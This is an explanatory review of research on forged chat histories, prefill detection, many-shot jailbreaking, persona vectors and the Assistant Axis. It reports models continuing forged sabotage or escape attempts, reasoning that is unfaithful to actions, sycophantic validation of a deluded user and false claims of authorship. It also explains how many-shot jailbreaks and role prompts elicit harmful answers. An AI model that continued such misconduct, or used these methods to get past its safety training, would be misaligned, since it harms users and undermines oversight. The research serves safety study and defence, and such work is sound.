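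Whether to call this recognition is debatable. A model's own text consists of tokens that it found likely, and a run of likely tokens may simply make it more confident about the next. G. and Lindsey tested this by adding a single token to a fixed text and measuring how the entropy changed. Write S for the token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given it, and H for the entropy beforehand. If H changes by ΔH, then approximately

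ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

On average, a token drawn from the model's own predictions has a surprise equal to H, so the first term measures how much more surprising a token was than expected. The sensitivity a was similar in the base and chat models, so even a base model becomes more certain after unsurprising text and less certain after surprising text. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where the model grew more certain even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected.

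G. and Lindsey also found directions in Llama's internal activity that track surprise. When they pushed the activity towards high surprise, the entropy of the next prediction rose. Part of what looks like self-recognition may therefore be an ongoing response to surprise, which the chat format strengthens. They leave open how the model recognizes its own text, but suggest that it probably relies on several clues at once.

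A model may be able to detect forged words partly because they conflict with what it had planned to say. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, chat Llama kept naming the same few foods, while the base model's choices were much more varied. The chat model seems to have more or less settled on a topic before its first word. G. and Lindsey then began its reply with "Haggis is". The rest of the reply had higher entropy when the prompt had asked for any food than when it had asked for a description of haggis. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but entropy rises according to the abstract, section heading and figure caption.) In the base model, the opening had the opposite effect, perhaps because it narrowed down a topic that was still undecided.

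A chat model that continues from an opening someone else wrote is in a measurably different state from one that continues its own, even when it carries on smoothly. The difference comes from how well the words fit the rest of the text, and doesn't mean that the model keeps a record of who wrote what.

### Checking the answer against the plan

Llama could also identify when its reply had been started for it, at least if the instructions gave a 50% chance of this and included a direction to look for signs. G. and Lindsey found what this judgment depends on by altering the model's internal state partway through.

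As a model reads a string, it stores intermediate results for each token, which later tokens use through attention. The results stored for the user's question appear to include the model's planned answer. G. and Lindsey took an exchange in which Llama had answered the open request about food with a topic it chose. They replaced the results stored for that request with those from the request to describe haggis, and left the answer unchanged. Llama then reported that someone had prefilled the answer, although it had written every word. With the right timing, they could produce this false alarm every time across eight subjects, from sport to philosophers.

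The reverse also worked. Llama detected the prefill when they started the reply to the open request with "Haggis is", but not after they swapped in the results from the request to describe haggis, so that the plan matched the prefill. Across the five subjects they tried, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. It then fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

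Llama's judgment therefore depends on whether the answer fits what the question led it to plan. A forger who correctly guesses what Llama would have said should go undetected. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Opus 4.5 could barely detect forgeries in its own style.

The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before Llama began to assess it. The comparison must therefore happen when the model gives its verdict, rather than while it writes. G. and Lindsey also tested whether the verdict depends on the internal signals for surprise and entropy, by splitting the swap's effect into a part within those signals and a part outside them. The part within the signals changed nothing on its own, while the part outside them reproduced the whole effect. Llama's ability to report a prefill thus uses a different mechanism from the one that makes it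 more certain on its own text.

This may help explain why detection and resistance are so weakly related in the behavioural tests, though the evidence comes from one older model and a handful of short prompts. It is also a reason to be careful with models' explanations of their verdicts. In one of the paper's sample transcripts, Llama supported a correct verdict by calling its first sentence more poetic than its usual tone. The swaps suggest that a clash between topic and plan can determine the verdict, whatever reason the model then gives. When Opus cites a thinking tag, that explanation may also be incomplete.

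### Forged misconduct as a safety test

Developers also forge histories to learn what a model would do if it had already begun to misbehave, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to an outside server. Advanced models seldom do such things unprompted, so testers write the start of the misbehavior themselves and see whether the model continues it.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* describes one such test, which used 500 artificial records of AI agents doing serious harm. The researchers cut each record off in its last quarter and had a model write the next step. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. But few models openly said that anything had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48% of cases.

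A model may score well on this test because it tends to return to good behaviour, or because it has worked out that the history is not its own. In the second case, the score is weak evidence of how the model would act after it had begun misbehaving itself. Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 suggest that the difference could matter. Once that model believed it had begun an attempt to escape, it usually continued, and Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to "a past instance of itself".

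When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 whether it had written the earlier messages, it disowned 88% of the forged histories. The test had no proper control, so this result doesn't establish that Opus can detect forgeries. A well-trained model might deny any serious misconduct, including its own. If Opus also disowned 88% of the histories in which it really had misbehaved, its balanced accuracy would be (88% + 12%) / 2, or 50%, which is no better than guessing. Ruling this out would require genuine examples of serious misconduct by Opus, which are hard to get.

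Controls were possible on harmless material, where each model had real histories of its own. The results depended heavily on the kind of material. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on records of programming work but 52% on everyday chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the programming records and 74% on the chats. When the question did not mention that text might have been inserted, most scores fell close to chance.

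Some of the successes came from accidental clues. The testing software had added tags containing encoded data to the end of GPT-5.2's messages. People viewing the records on screen could not see these tags, but the models received them as text. Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages. On the chats, the tags shifted its answers by 24 percentage points.

GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were also more likely to say they had written a programming session if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a session in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the programming sessions, including most of its own successful ones. A habit of disowning text could produce a figure like 88% even in a model that cannot detect forgery.

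Fourteen models were also compared on the same 198 conversations, some of which had one assistant message replaced by another model's. Opus 4.6 did best, rating an altered message as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini did so only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The unaltered messages came from public collections of conversations, not from the models being tested, so the test measures how well a model spots an inconsistency more than how well it recognizes its own writing.

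Across all the conversations, each model raised the possibility of tampering unprompted less than 1% of the time after these replacements. In one conversation, about a Holocaust denier, the researchers inserted a message about programming software. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100%, but when only told to continue, it went on with the original subject as if the message were not there. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model accepts the history as its own just because it doesn't mention tampering.

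Outside experts now use forged histories to assess new models. The UK AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic, has built a test in which the model's supposed earlier reasoning and actions show it starting to sabotage safety research. The institute ran its sabotage tests on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and on two older models. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Mythos Preview continued such attempts more often than earlier models did. When it did, its written reasoning was also a much less faithful account of its actions than that of the other Claude models.

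The Mythos result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of models spotting the forgery and behaving better on the test, because if that were the only effect of spotting it, a more capable model should have scored better. But a model might also continue because it has concluded that the history is staged and nothing is at stake, and the rate of continuation alone cannot rule this out. Testers can narrow the possibilities by asking the model after each run who wrote the earlier steps, and by checking the exact text it receives for stray tags. They can also write the forged steps in the model's own style, which reduced detection by Opus 4.5 almost to zero.

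## Why do many examples of a behaviour in the prompt change the next answer?

After one forged answer, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes went back to its own preference. Several hundred forged answers that all favour the same option are much harder for a model to resist. People also drift towards the behaviour of a group around them, but nobody can show a person two hundred answers that she appears to have just given.

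The effect depends on an ability that developers value, called in-context learning. If a prompt lists ten English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with an eleventh English word, the model will usually supply the French without being asked to translate. In-context learning doesn't change the network's weights, so the model loses what it picked up once the examples are removed from the prompt. Each example is called a shot, so using many of them is called many-shot prompting. Prompts with hundreds of shots became practical during 2023, when the longest inputs that models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million.

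### Hundreds of forged exchanges

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used these longer inputs against the leading models of the time. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. They had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of questions with compliant answers. They then shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, added the question they wanted answered, and sent it all as a single query. This required the developer interface, because chat apps such as ChatGPT did not let users insert a false history.

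Most of the tests used Claude 2.0. Some of the questions were requests for help with things like weapons and disinformation. Others were yes-or-no questions that measure a personality trait such as psychopathy. The last set was harmless questions, and the examples showed the assistant insulting the user who asked them.

Five examples did not work at all on the insults or the violent and deceitful requests, while 256 worked consistently. Compliance with the harmful requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, around 128 examples were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B to adopt the trait. These personality results bear most directly on persuasion, because the answers contain no dangerous information and only the model's description of itself changes.

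### The power law

Counting harmful replies reveals little while they are still rare, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to them. They found that it followed a simple formula:

−E[log P(response | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of a particular harmful response after n examples, and E means the average over many questions. The left side is large when the response is unlikely and falls towards zero as the response becomes certain. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches with unlimited examples. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and researchers call C the intercept and α the slope.

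As a made-up example, if C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is 0, then with 4 examples the left side is 5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.7%. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the left side, so the probability rises to 8% with 16 examples, 29% with 64 and 54% with 256.

In-context learning follows the same kind of law on tasks unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, it could be difficult to prevent the jailbreak without damaging the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. They also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that on many tasks the larger ones had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples.

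Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. In the made-up case, training that doubled C to 20 would raise the number of examples needed for a 54% probability from 256 to 1,024. That may be enough for a model with a short input limit, but a long enough prompt would still produce the behaviour. Cutting α to 0.1 instead would be far more effective, since 256 examples would then give a probability of only 0.3%.

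Anil and colleagues then trained a model against this attack, teaching it to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested it with up to thirty. The intercept again rose and the slope hardly changed, whether they trained the model to imitate good answers or penalised it for bad ones.

### Later defences

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, and others contained long runs of bad examples that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags for the forged dialogue. The rest placed the dialogue inside the user's message with invented tags, as an attacker might if the software stripped out the real ones.

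After 48 examples of insults, a judging model rated 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, against 100% of the retrained model's. On one set of harmful questions, retraining raised the figure from 56% to 98%. The slope also flattened, and remained downward on only one of four test sets. On that set, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, about four times what the model's input could hold.

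The retrained model could still learn from examples. It did as well as before on a puzzle that it could solve only by working out the rule from the prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests. So training can remove one of the two abilities and leave the other, at least in a small model with a short input. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this result to the invented tags, without which the training did not generalise beyond its own examples.

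A simpler defence is to put a warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt. With 205 examples of deception, this cut the attack's success rate against Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead cut it only to 54%. The 205 compliant answers heavily outnumber a few refusals, but a warning can change what all 205 mean by suggesting that somebody staged them.

The slopes measured so far come mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024. Studies of more recent models have found that long inputs affect refusals whatever they contain. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the inputs of AI agents and found that refusal rates shifted in unexpected directions. Models advertised as accepting a million tokens or more already performed much worse at 100,000. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) cites follow-up work in which even harmless or meaningless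 repetition had an effect. However, length cannot explain the whole effect, because some equally long prompts had no effect on Claude 2.0 when their examples were on the wrong subject.

### Fourteen examples

The persona selection model treats the examples as evidence about who is answering. Suppose that a model allows for two characters: its usual Assistant, and a rogue who behaves as the examples show. Before any examples, the odds on the rogue are 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that the rogue is twice as likely as the Assistant to have given each answer in the prompt. By Bayes's rule, each example then doubles the odds, and after n examples they are

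2ⁿ / 10,000

| Examples | Odds on the rogue | Probability of the rogue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.0032 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 13 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 14 | 1.64 | 62% |
| 20 | 105 | 99% |

The rogue becomes more likely than not at the fourteenth example. Each example doubles the odds, but for a long time almost nothing seems to change. Safety training that made the rogue a thousand times less likely initially would delay this only to the twenty-fourth example, because ten doublings make up a factor of about a thousand.

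The two-character model gives the wrong curve, though. In the model, each example after about the twentieth halves the remaining distance to the floor. Under a power law with α at 0.5, going from 20 examples to 21 closes only about 2% of the distance, and halving it takes 80 examples in total. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the model's line is nearly flat at first and then falls steeply, while Anil and colleagues found one that was close to straight. The model gives a different curve because it counts every example as independent evidence, which makes the odds grow exponentially.

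Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, relax this by letting the model learn more or less from each example than a full Bayesian update would allow. Their formula is

P(next) = [w_shown × P_shown^(kn+1) + w_other × P_other^(kn+1)] / [w_shown × P_shown^(kn) + w_other × P_other^(kn)]

Here w_shown is the prior probability of the behaviour in the examples, and P_shown is the probability of each example if that behaviour is the right one. w_other and P_other are the same quantities for the alternative, and k measures how much the model learns per example. When k is 1 and P_shown is twice P_other, the formula reduces to the calculation above. If k is 0.5 instead, the shown behaviour becomes more probable than the alternative at the twenty-seventh example.

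The coefficient stretches the curve, but the curve still ends exponentially, so it is not a power law. The difference is hard to see over the measurable range. On small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.049 and the power law 0.062. On seven real models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the errors when fitting the curves were 0.163 and 0.168, and most differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

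Their formula is useful partly because its terms have a meaning. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training and found that the training had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour but had not stopped the examples from bringing that behaviour back. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding about intercepts and slopes.

### How much each sentence counts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already turned the mixture of characters into a theorem. They write the model's distribution over text as

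P = w × P_bad + (1 − w) × P_good

where w is the weight of the badly behaved part before any prompt. They assume that the two parts stay distinguishable. That is, each sentence written by the bad part adds, on average, at least β to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. The theorem then guarantees a prompt that makes the whole model behave like P_bad, of length

(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

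in sentences, where ε is how close the match has to be. However small w is, the prompt exists, so long as w is not zero. The model tips over at about log(1/w)/β sentences. In the earlier example that is 9.21/0.69, or 13.3, which again makes the fourteenth example the decisive one.

A real sentence can do far more than double the odds. For traits and opinions such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 in Llama models, so one sentence multiplies the odds by at least 148. They estimated that the chat version of Llama 2 13B would stop being agreeable after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. The estimate is rough because nobody can extract the bad part of a model, so they used a copy of the model trained to be disagreeable instead.

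An analysis of conversations helps explain why it matters that the attacker forges the model's replies. In an ordinary chat, a well-behaved model declines the first bad request, and that refusal makes further good behaviour more likely. The user then has to add enough text to outweigh the model's own replies. A many-shot prompt avoids this resistance because the attacker writes both sides of the conversation.

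Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the version without safety training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. The unchanged slopes in the Claude and Llama experiments show no such increase, though those experiments measured something slightly different.

An appendix to their paper relaxes the assumption that β stays constant, letting it shrink as the prompt gets longer. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build a similar discount into the calculation itself. In their model,

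log odds = b + g × nˢ

where b is the logarithm of the prior odds, g is the strength of the evidence, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later examples count for less. Setting s to 1 restores the simple version. With s at 0.5 and the same starting figures, the tipping point moves from the fourteenth example to the 177th, which is much more like the numbers that Anil and colleagues needed.

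The discount makes the curve fall less steeply, but doesn't make it an exact power law. It was also included because earlier researchers had observed power laws, and nobody has derived it from how a model works. One plausible reason for the discount is that the examples overlap, so the hundredth insult reveals little about the speaker that the first ninety-nine didn't.

### Copying a pattern or inferring a speaker

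A language model whose answers fit a Bayesian formula well might just be copying earlier text rather than inferring a character. Such models contain circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. Anil and colleagues analysed a simplified mathematical model of these heads and found two mechanisms that produce power laws without involving a character.

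Experiments with personality questions show that a model copying the examples in its prompt must at least be relating each answer to the content of its question, rather than repeating the most frequent word. Bigelow and colleagues used sets of 1,000 questions, each asking the model whether it would say a certain statement, for example that it will do whatever it takes to get what it wants. The answer that fits the trait is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model that repeated one word would match the trait half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came close to complete agreement with the trait within 128 examples. The same happened with opinions, such as the belief that life has no meaning.

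The model could change its answer because it has learned a rule from the examples rather than a character. To show that their approach applies more generally, Bigelow and colleagues also tested a task with no persona, in which the model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative after seeing examples with the labels switched around. They found similar results. If the S-shaped curve came from recognising a type of person, it should have been absent or different in this task, so its shape cannot settle whether the model learns a rule or a character.

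Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it compliant answers on other subjects. Examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception itself. This suggests that the model was working out what sort of assistant gives such answers, since an assistant that complies on every other subject will presumably comply on this one. If it were copying the nearest match, the varied examples should have done worse than the examples about deception.

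That favours inference over close copying, but the model may still be inferring a rule, such as "answer every question", rather than a personality. One experiment suggests a rule. When the researchers swapped the user and assistant tags, so that the bad answers were attributed to the user, the intercept changed but the slope did not. If the model had been inferring the Assistant's character from its past answers, the swap should have changed the slope too. However, as the examples accumulated, the model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the normal ones, so it may have inferred from the pattern of the dialogue which speaker was the assistant.

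### Persona vectors

Another way to test for a character is to look for one inside the network. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) explains how to find one, using altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The model answers the same questions under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it. Another model scores each answer for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep only the pairs in which the encouraged answer scored at least 50 and the discouraged one scored less. For each answer in these pairs, they average the activity at a given layer over all its tokens. The vector is the average difference:

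v = (1/|S|) × Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

S is the set of pairs, and Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the average activity for the altruistic and the selfish answer in pair i. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process can start from just a plain-language description of the trait. Researchers can then measure how far the model's activity lies along v, or add a multiple of v as the model writes, which they call steering.

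Chen and colleagues (2025) found such vectors for seven traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in two small open models. *Where is the Mind?* recounts that the vectors predicted how a model's personality would shift after training on narrow material, and that subtracting the relevant vector suppressed the shift. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found usable vectors in OLMo-3 after about 0.22% of the first phase of training, and these could still steer the finished chat model. A base model therefore has traits like these available long before anyone trains it to be an assistant, as the persona selection model requires.

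Bigelow and colleagues combined steering with many-shot prompting. They added a vector for each trait with strength m, which extends their formula to

log odds = b + g × nˢ + a × m

where a is the effect of each unit of steering. If examples and steering both change how probable the model finds a character, their effects should simply add up on this scale, and steering towards the trait should reduce the number of examples needed. In the earlier illustration, steering that made the prior odds ten times higher would bring the tipping point down from the 177th example to the 100th. That is the pattern they found in Llama. Predictions for strengths of steering that they had left out of the fitting correlated with the model's real probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted tipping points matched the observed ones almost as well.

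The effects of examples and steering add up neatly, which copying does not obviously predict. This is good evidence that both act on a shared quantity inside the model. That quantity is sometimes a trait, but apparently it need not be, because the formula also worked on the switched financial labels, where the vector represents a task rather than a person.

### Narrow examples and broad conduct

As with a prefill, if the examples change the model's character, its answers to unrelated questions should change too. A model that only copied the pattern in a prompt full of reckless financial advice would be reckless about money and otherwise behave normally.

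According to *Where is the Mind?*, experiments by Afonin and colleagues (2025) and Ududec and colleagues (2026) showed that conversations built from risky financial advice, or from historical facts about Hitler, could push a post-trained model into broadly malicious behaviour with no further training. Ududec and colleagues also found it difficult to reverse the change. We would expect such a broad change if the model had inferred a speaker from the examples. The difficulty of reversing it is weaker evidence for this, because the examples are still in the prompt and a model that was only copying them would continue to do so.

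The effect resembles what happens when training on insecure code makes a model malicious in general. Researchers know more about the internals of that case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions, present before the harmful training, that four unrelated kinds of bad data all affected. Blocking these directions throughout training cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the misbehaviour broader, much as varied examples worked better than narrow ones in a prompt. Because the study concerns training, it is at best a guide to what examples in a prompt do.

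A prompt can also suggest a speaker without showing the behaviour at all. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions and answers about the life of an unnamed historical person. The more of these the prompt contained, the more the model answered as that person. The researchers also measured the model's internal score for the truth of various false statements, some of which the person would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light. After 32 biographical details, the scores for these statements had separated from the scores for falsehoods the person would have rejected. The gap was about half as large as the one produced by an explicit description of the character.

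No example mentioned the aether, so the model had no answer to copy. Neither neutral facts nor details from several people's lives had this effect, which suggests that the details have to fit together into one person. But the change was shallow. The model's overall sense of what is true shifted very little, while harmful training, like that on insecure code, shifted it considerably. A prompt full of misconduct might change the model more deeply than a biography does, but Sturgeon and colleagues did not test one.

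If a model does infer a speaker, it has to carry that inference from one turn to the next. *Where is the Mind?* tests how this happens in a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the assistant had come to describe itself as a conscious being. The experiment left the text unchanged but shifted the model's stored internal results for the assistant's earlier turns by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, the direction that tracks how far a model is operating as its default Assistant. With the original results, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times it was asked who it was. With the shifted results, it always said it was a language model.

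If the words alone determined what came next, the two versions should have given the same answer. The edit could have disrupted the input to a copying circuit as well as the character, and the experiment covers only one conversation with one model. Still, across twelve further questions about experience, morality and safety, the altered model's answers also moved most of the way back towards the ordinary Assistant, from 5.5 to 2.1 on a nine-point scale. A change across so many subjects is easier to explain if the earlier turns had passed on a character as well as a pattern of words.

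## What happens to a model's values and beliefs when it plays a part?

A prompt full of examples suggests a character without naming one, but a user can also tell the model whom to play. Suppose a user wants a model to defend lying to a friend, which it would normally advise against. The user could tell it to answer as a con artist, ask for a short story in which a con artist defends the lie, or say that the friend is imaginary and the answer has no consequences.

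The requests that people tend to call role play change different things. Assigning the model a character changes who is speaking. In a story, the Assistant is still the author, and a con artist's opinions belong to a character it is writing about. Telling the model that the friend it would be lying to is imaginary changes what is at stake, but not who is speaking. This comes closest to giving the model a reason to comply, since lying to an imaginary person hurts no one, but the model usually can't check whether the friend is imaginary.

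### Playing a character and writing about one

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared what happens inside a model when it plays a character and when it writes about one. They gave Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, thousands of emotional messages, which it answered as itself or as a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. In response to other prompts, it wrote stories in which a character expressed an emotion.

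To compare these settings, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many small components called features. They worked out what a feature did by strengthening or weakening it and seeing how the model's text changed.

The assigned characters had a lot in common with the Assistant. At the middle of the three layers examined, role play shared 44 of the selected features with the Assistant's ordinary replies, while stories shared only 7. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from every assigned character, including the dog. With one exception, features tied to the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of stories.

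Danilov and colleagues found that role play and stories also shared an "immersive simulation mode" that ordinary replies mostly lacked, and they trace it mainly to two features. When they suppressed these features, the model tended to return to the Assistant's way of speaking and to introduce its portrayal instead of simply giving it. One of the features was active in 4.3% of ordinary replies, but in 23% of replies to users who expressed stress. In those replies, the Assistant sometimes became theatrical and added stage directions, though nobody had asked it to play a role. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern, but drifted into this mode over several turns.

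In these small models, an assigned character is still largely the Assistant with a new manner and subject matter, so one might expect it to keep most of the Assistant's values.

### Mapping 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, compared many more characters in three larger open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The study used 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, with five instructions for each. It also used 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role.

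Another model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character or not in character at all. The researchers discarded the answers that were not in character. For each role, they averaged the network's activity over all the tokens of the remaining answers, treating full and partial portrayals separately, so a role such as robot could have two vectors. They then looked for the directions in which these vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or eccentric characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers and consultants. When a model answered as itself, its activity lay almost at the reviewers' end.

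They defined the Assistant Axis as

v = A − (1/R) × Σ rᵢ

where A is the average activity when the model answers as itself, rᵢ is the vector for full portrayals of role i, and R is the number of roles that have such a vector. Whereas a persona vector tracks a single trait, this one tracks how close the model is to its default character.

Pushing a model's activity along the axis changes how completely it takes on a role. When researchers instructed Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a large language model. After a push away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push produced a coder called C-17 who prayed to the god of the code. Extreme pushes often produced mystical prose like this.

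The axis exists before post-training creates the Assistant. When the analysis was repeated on the base version of Gemma, the main directions were nearly identical. Axes taken from two chat models were also used to steer the corresponding base models as they finished sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced completions with more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have started from helpful human characters that the base model could already write, then added the knowledge of being an AI.

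### From a part to a harmful answer

When the researchers asked the three models harmful questions directly, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the answers were harmful. When an instruction first assigned the models a character, between 65.3% and 88.5% were. Other researchers had written these instructions specifically to get models to comply, using characters such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence. The results therefore show the effect of characters chosen to elicit harmful answers, and a model told to be a librarian would presumably behave much better.

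In another experiment, the model took on each of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question, then received a harmful question in the next turn. The further its first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often its second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation.

How often the model gives harmful answers also depends a good deal on which character it plays. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The angel's instruction, as Anthropic quotes it in a summary for general readers, began "You are an angel, a celestial guardian embodying pure benevolence". If a role worked only by moving the model away from its safety training, the angel should have given harmful answers as often as the demon, so the model evidently also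 draws on what it has learned about angels and demons. When the model stayed close to the Assistant, harmful answers were very rare whatever the role.

### Capping the activity

The researchers used the axis to build a safeguard called activation capping. At certain layers, for every token, the software makes the change

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the network's activity at that layer, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activity lies along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the activity lies at 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If it lies at 2, the smaller of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the software adds 3v, which raises the position to 5. The method therefore changes the activity only when it is too far from the Assistant.

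The best results came from setting τ near the Assistant's typical position and capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60% (roughly half, according to Anthropic's summary) without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The cap is only a partial defence, because a model that gave harmful answers 80% of the time without it would still give them about a third of the time.

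Capping did not stop the models from playing parts. In one conversation, Qwen's role was an information broker who helps with insider trading. With the cap on, it accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A model can apparently keep a character's name and manner without adopting the character's willingness to break the law.

### Drifting without instructions

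Models can also leave the Assistant's usual range when nobody assigns them a role. Three leading models played the users in test conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature.

The content of a user's latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on where it was before. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, because what a user says next depends on the conversation so far.

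In the insider-trading conversation without the cap, questions about the broker's past moved Qwen further from the Assistant, while requests for ordinary explanations moved it back toward the Assistant. After enough explanations, it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

Ordinary work may not always have this steadying effect. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long programming sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. Replacing the history with a summary, as software often does when a session gets too long, did not reliably reset them. The coding conversations in *The Assistant Axis* were much shorter, which could explain the difference, and the two studies also measured drift differently.

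In one of the longer case studies in *The Assistant Axis*, a simulated user became convinced that they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen. Qwen was cautious at first, but by the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it was replying, "You're touching the edges of something real". When its activations were capped, Qwen continued to hedge.

### What counts as true in a conversation

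The change in Qwen's words does not show whether its internal record of what is true also changed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, investigated this with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions about what the model is and about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. "Yes" was correct for half of the questions. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its internal activity as it read the answer. They then used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to find the direction in that activity that best separated true answers from false ones.

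Lampinen and colleagues' first version of this direction failed an easy test. They told Gemma that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with reversed answers. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the direction now scored false answers as true. The direction may have been tracking which answer Gemma was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To fix this, they refitted it with opposite-day conversations among the training examples, still labelled by the real facts. The new direction had to pick out the truth whether or not Gemma was supposed to state it.

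They summarised each result with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

The sum runs over all questions q, and φ is the score of an answer along the direction. If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin, and if the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means the model's activity marks false answers as true.

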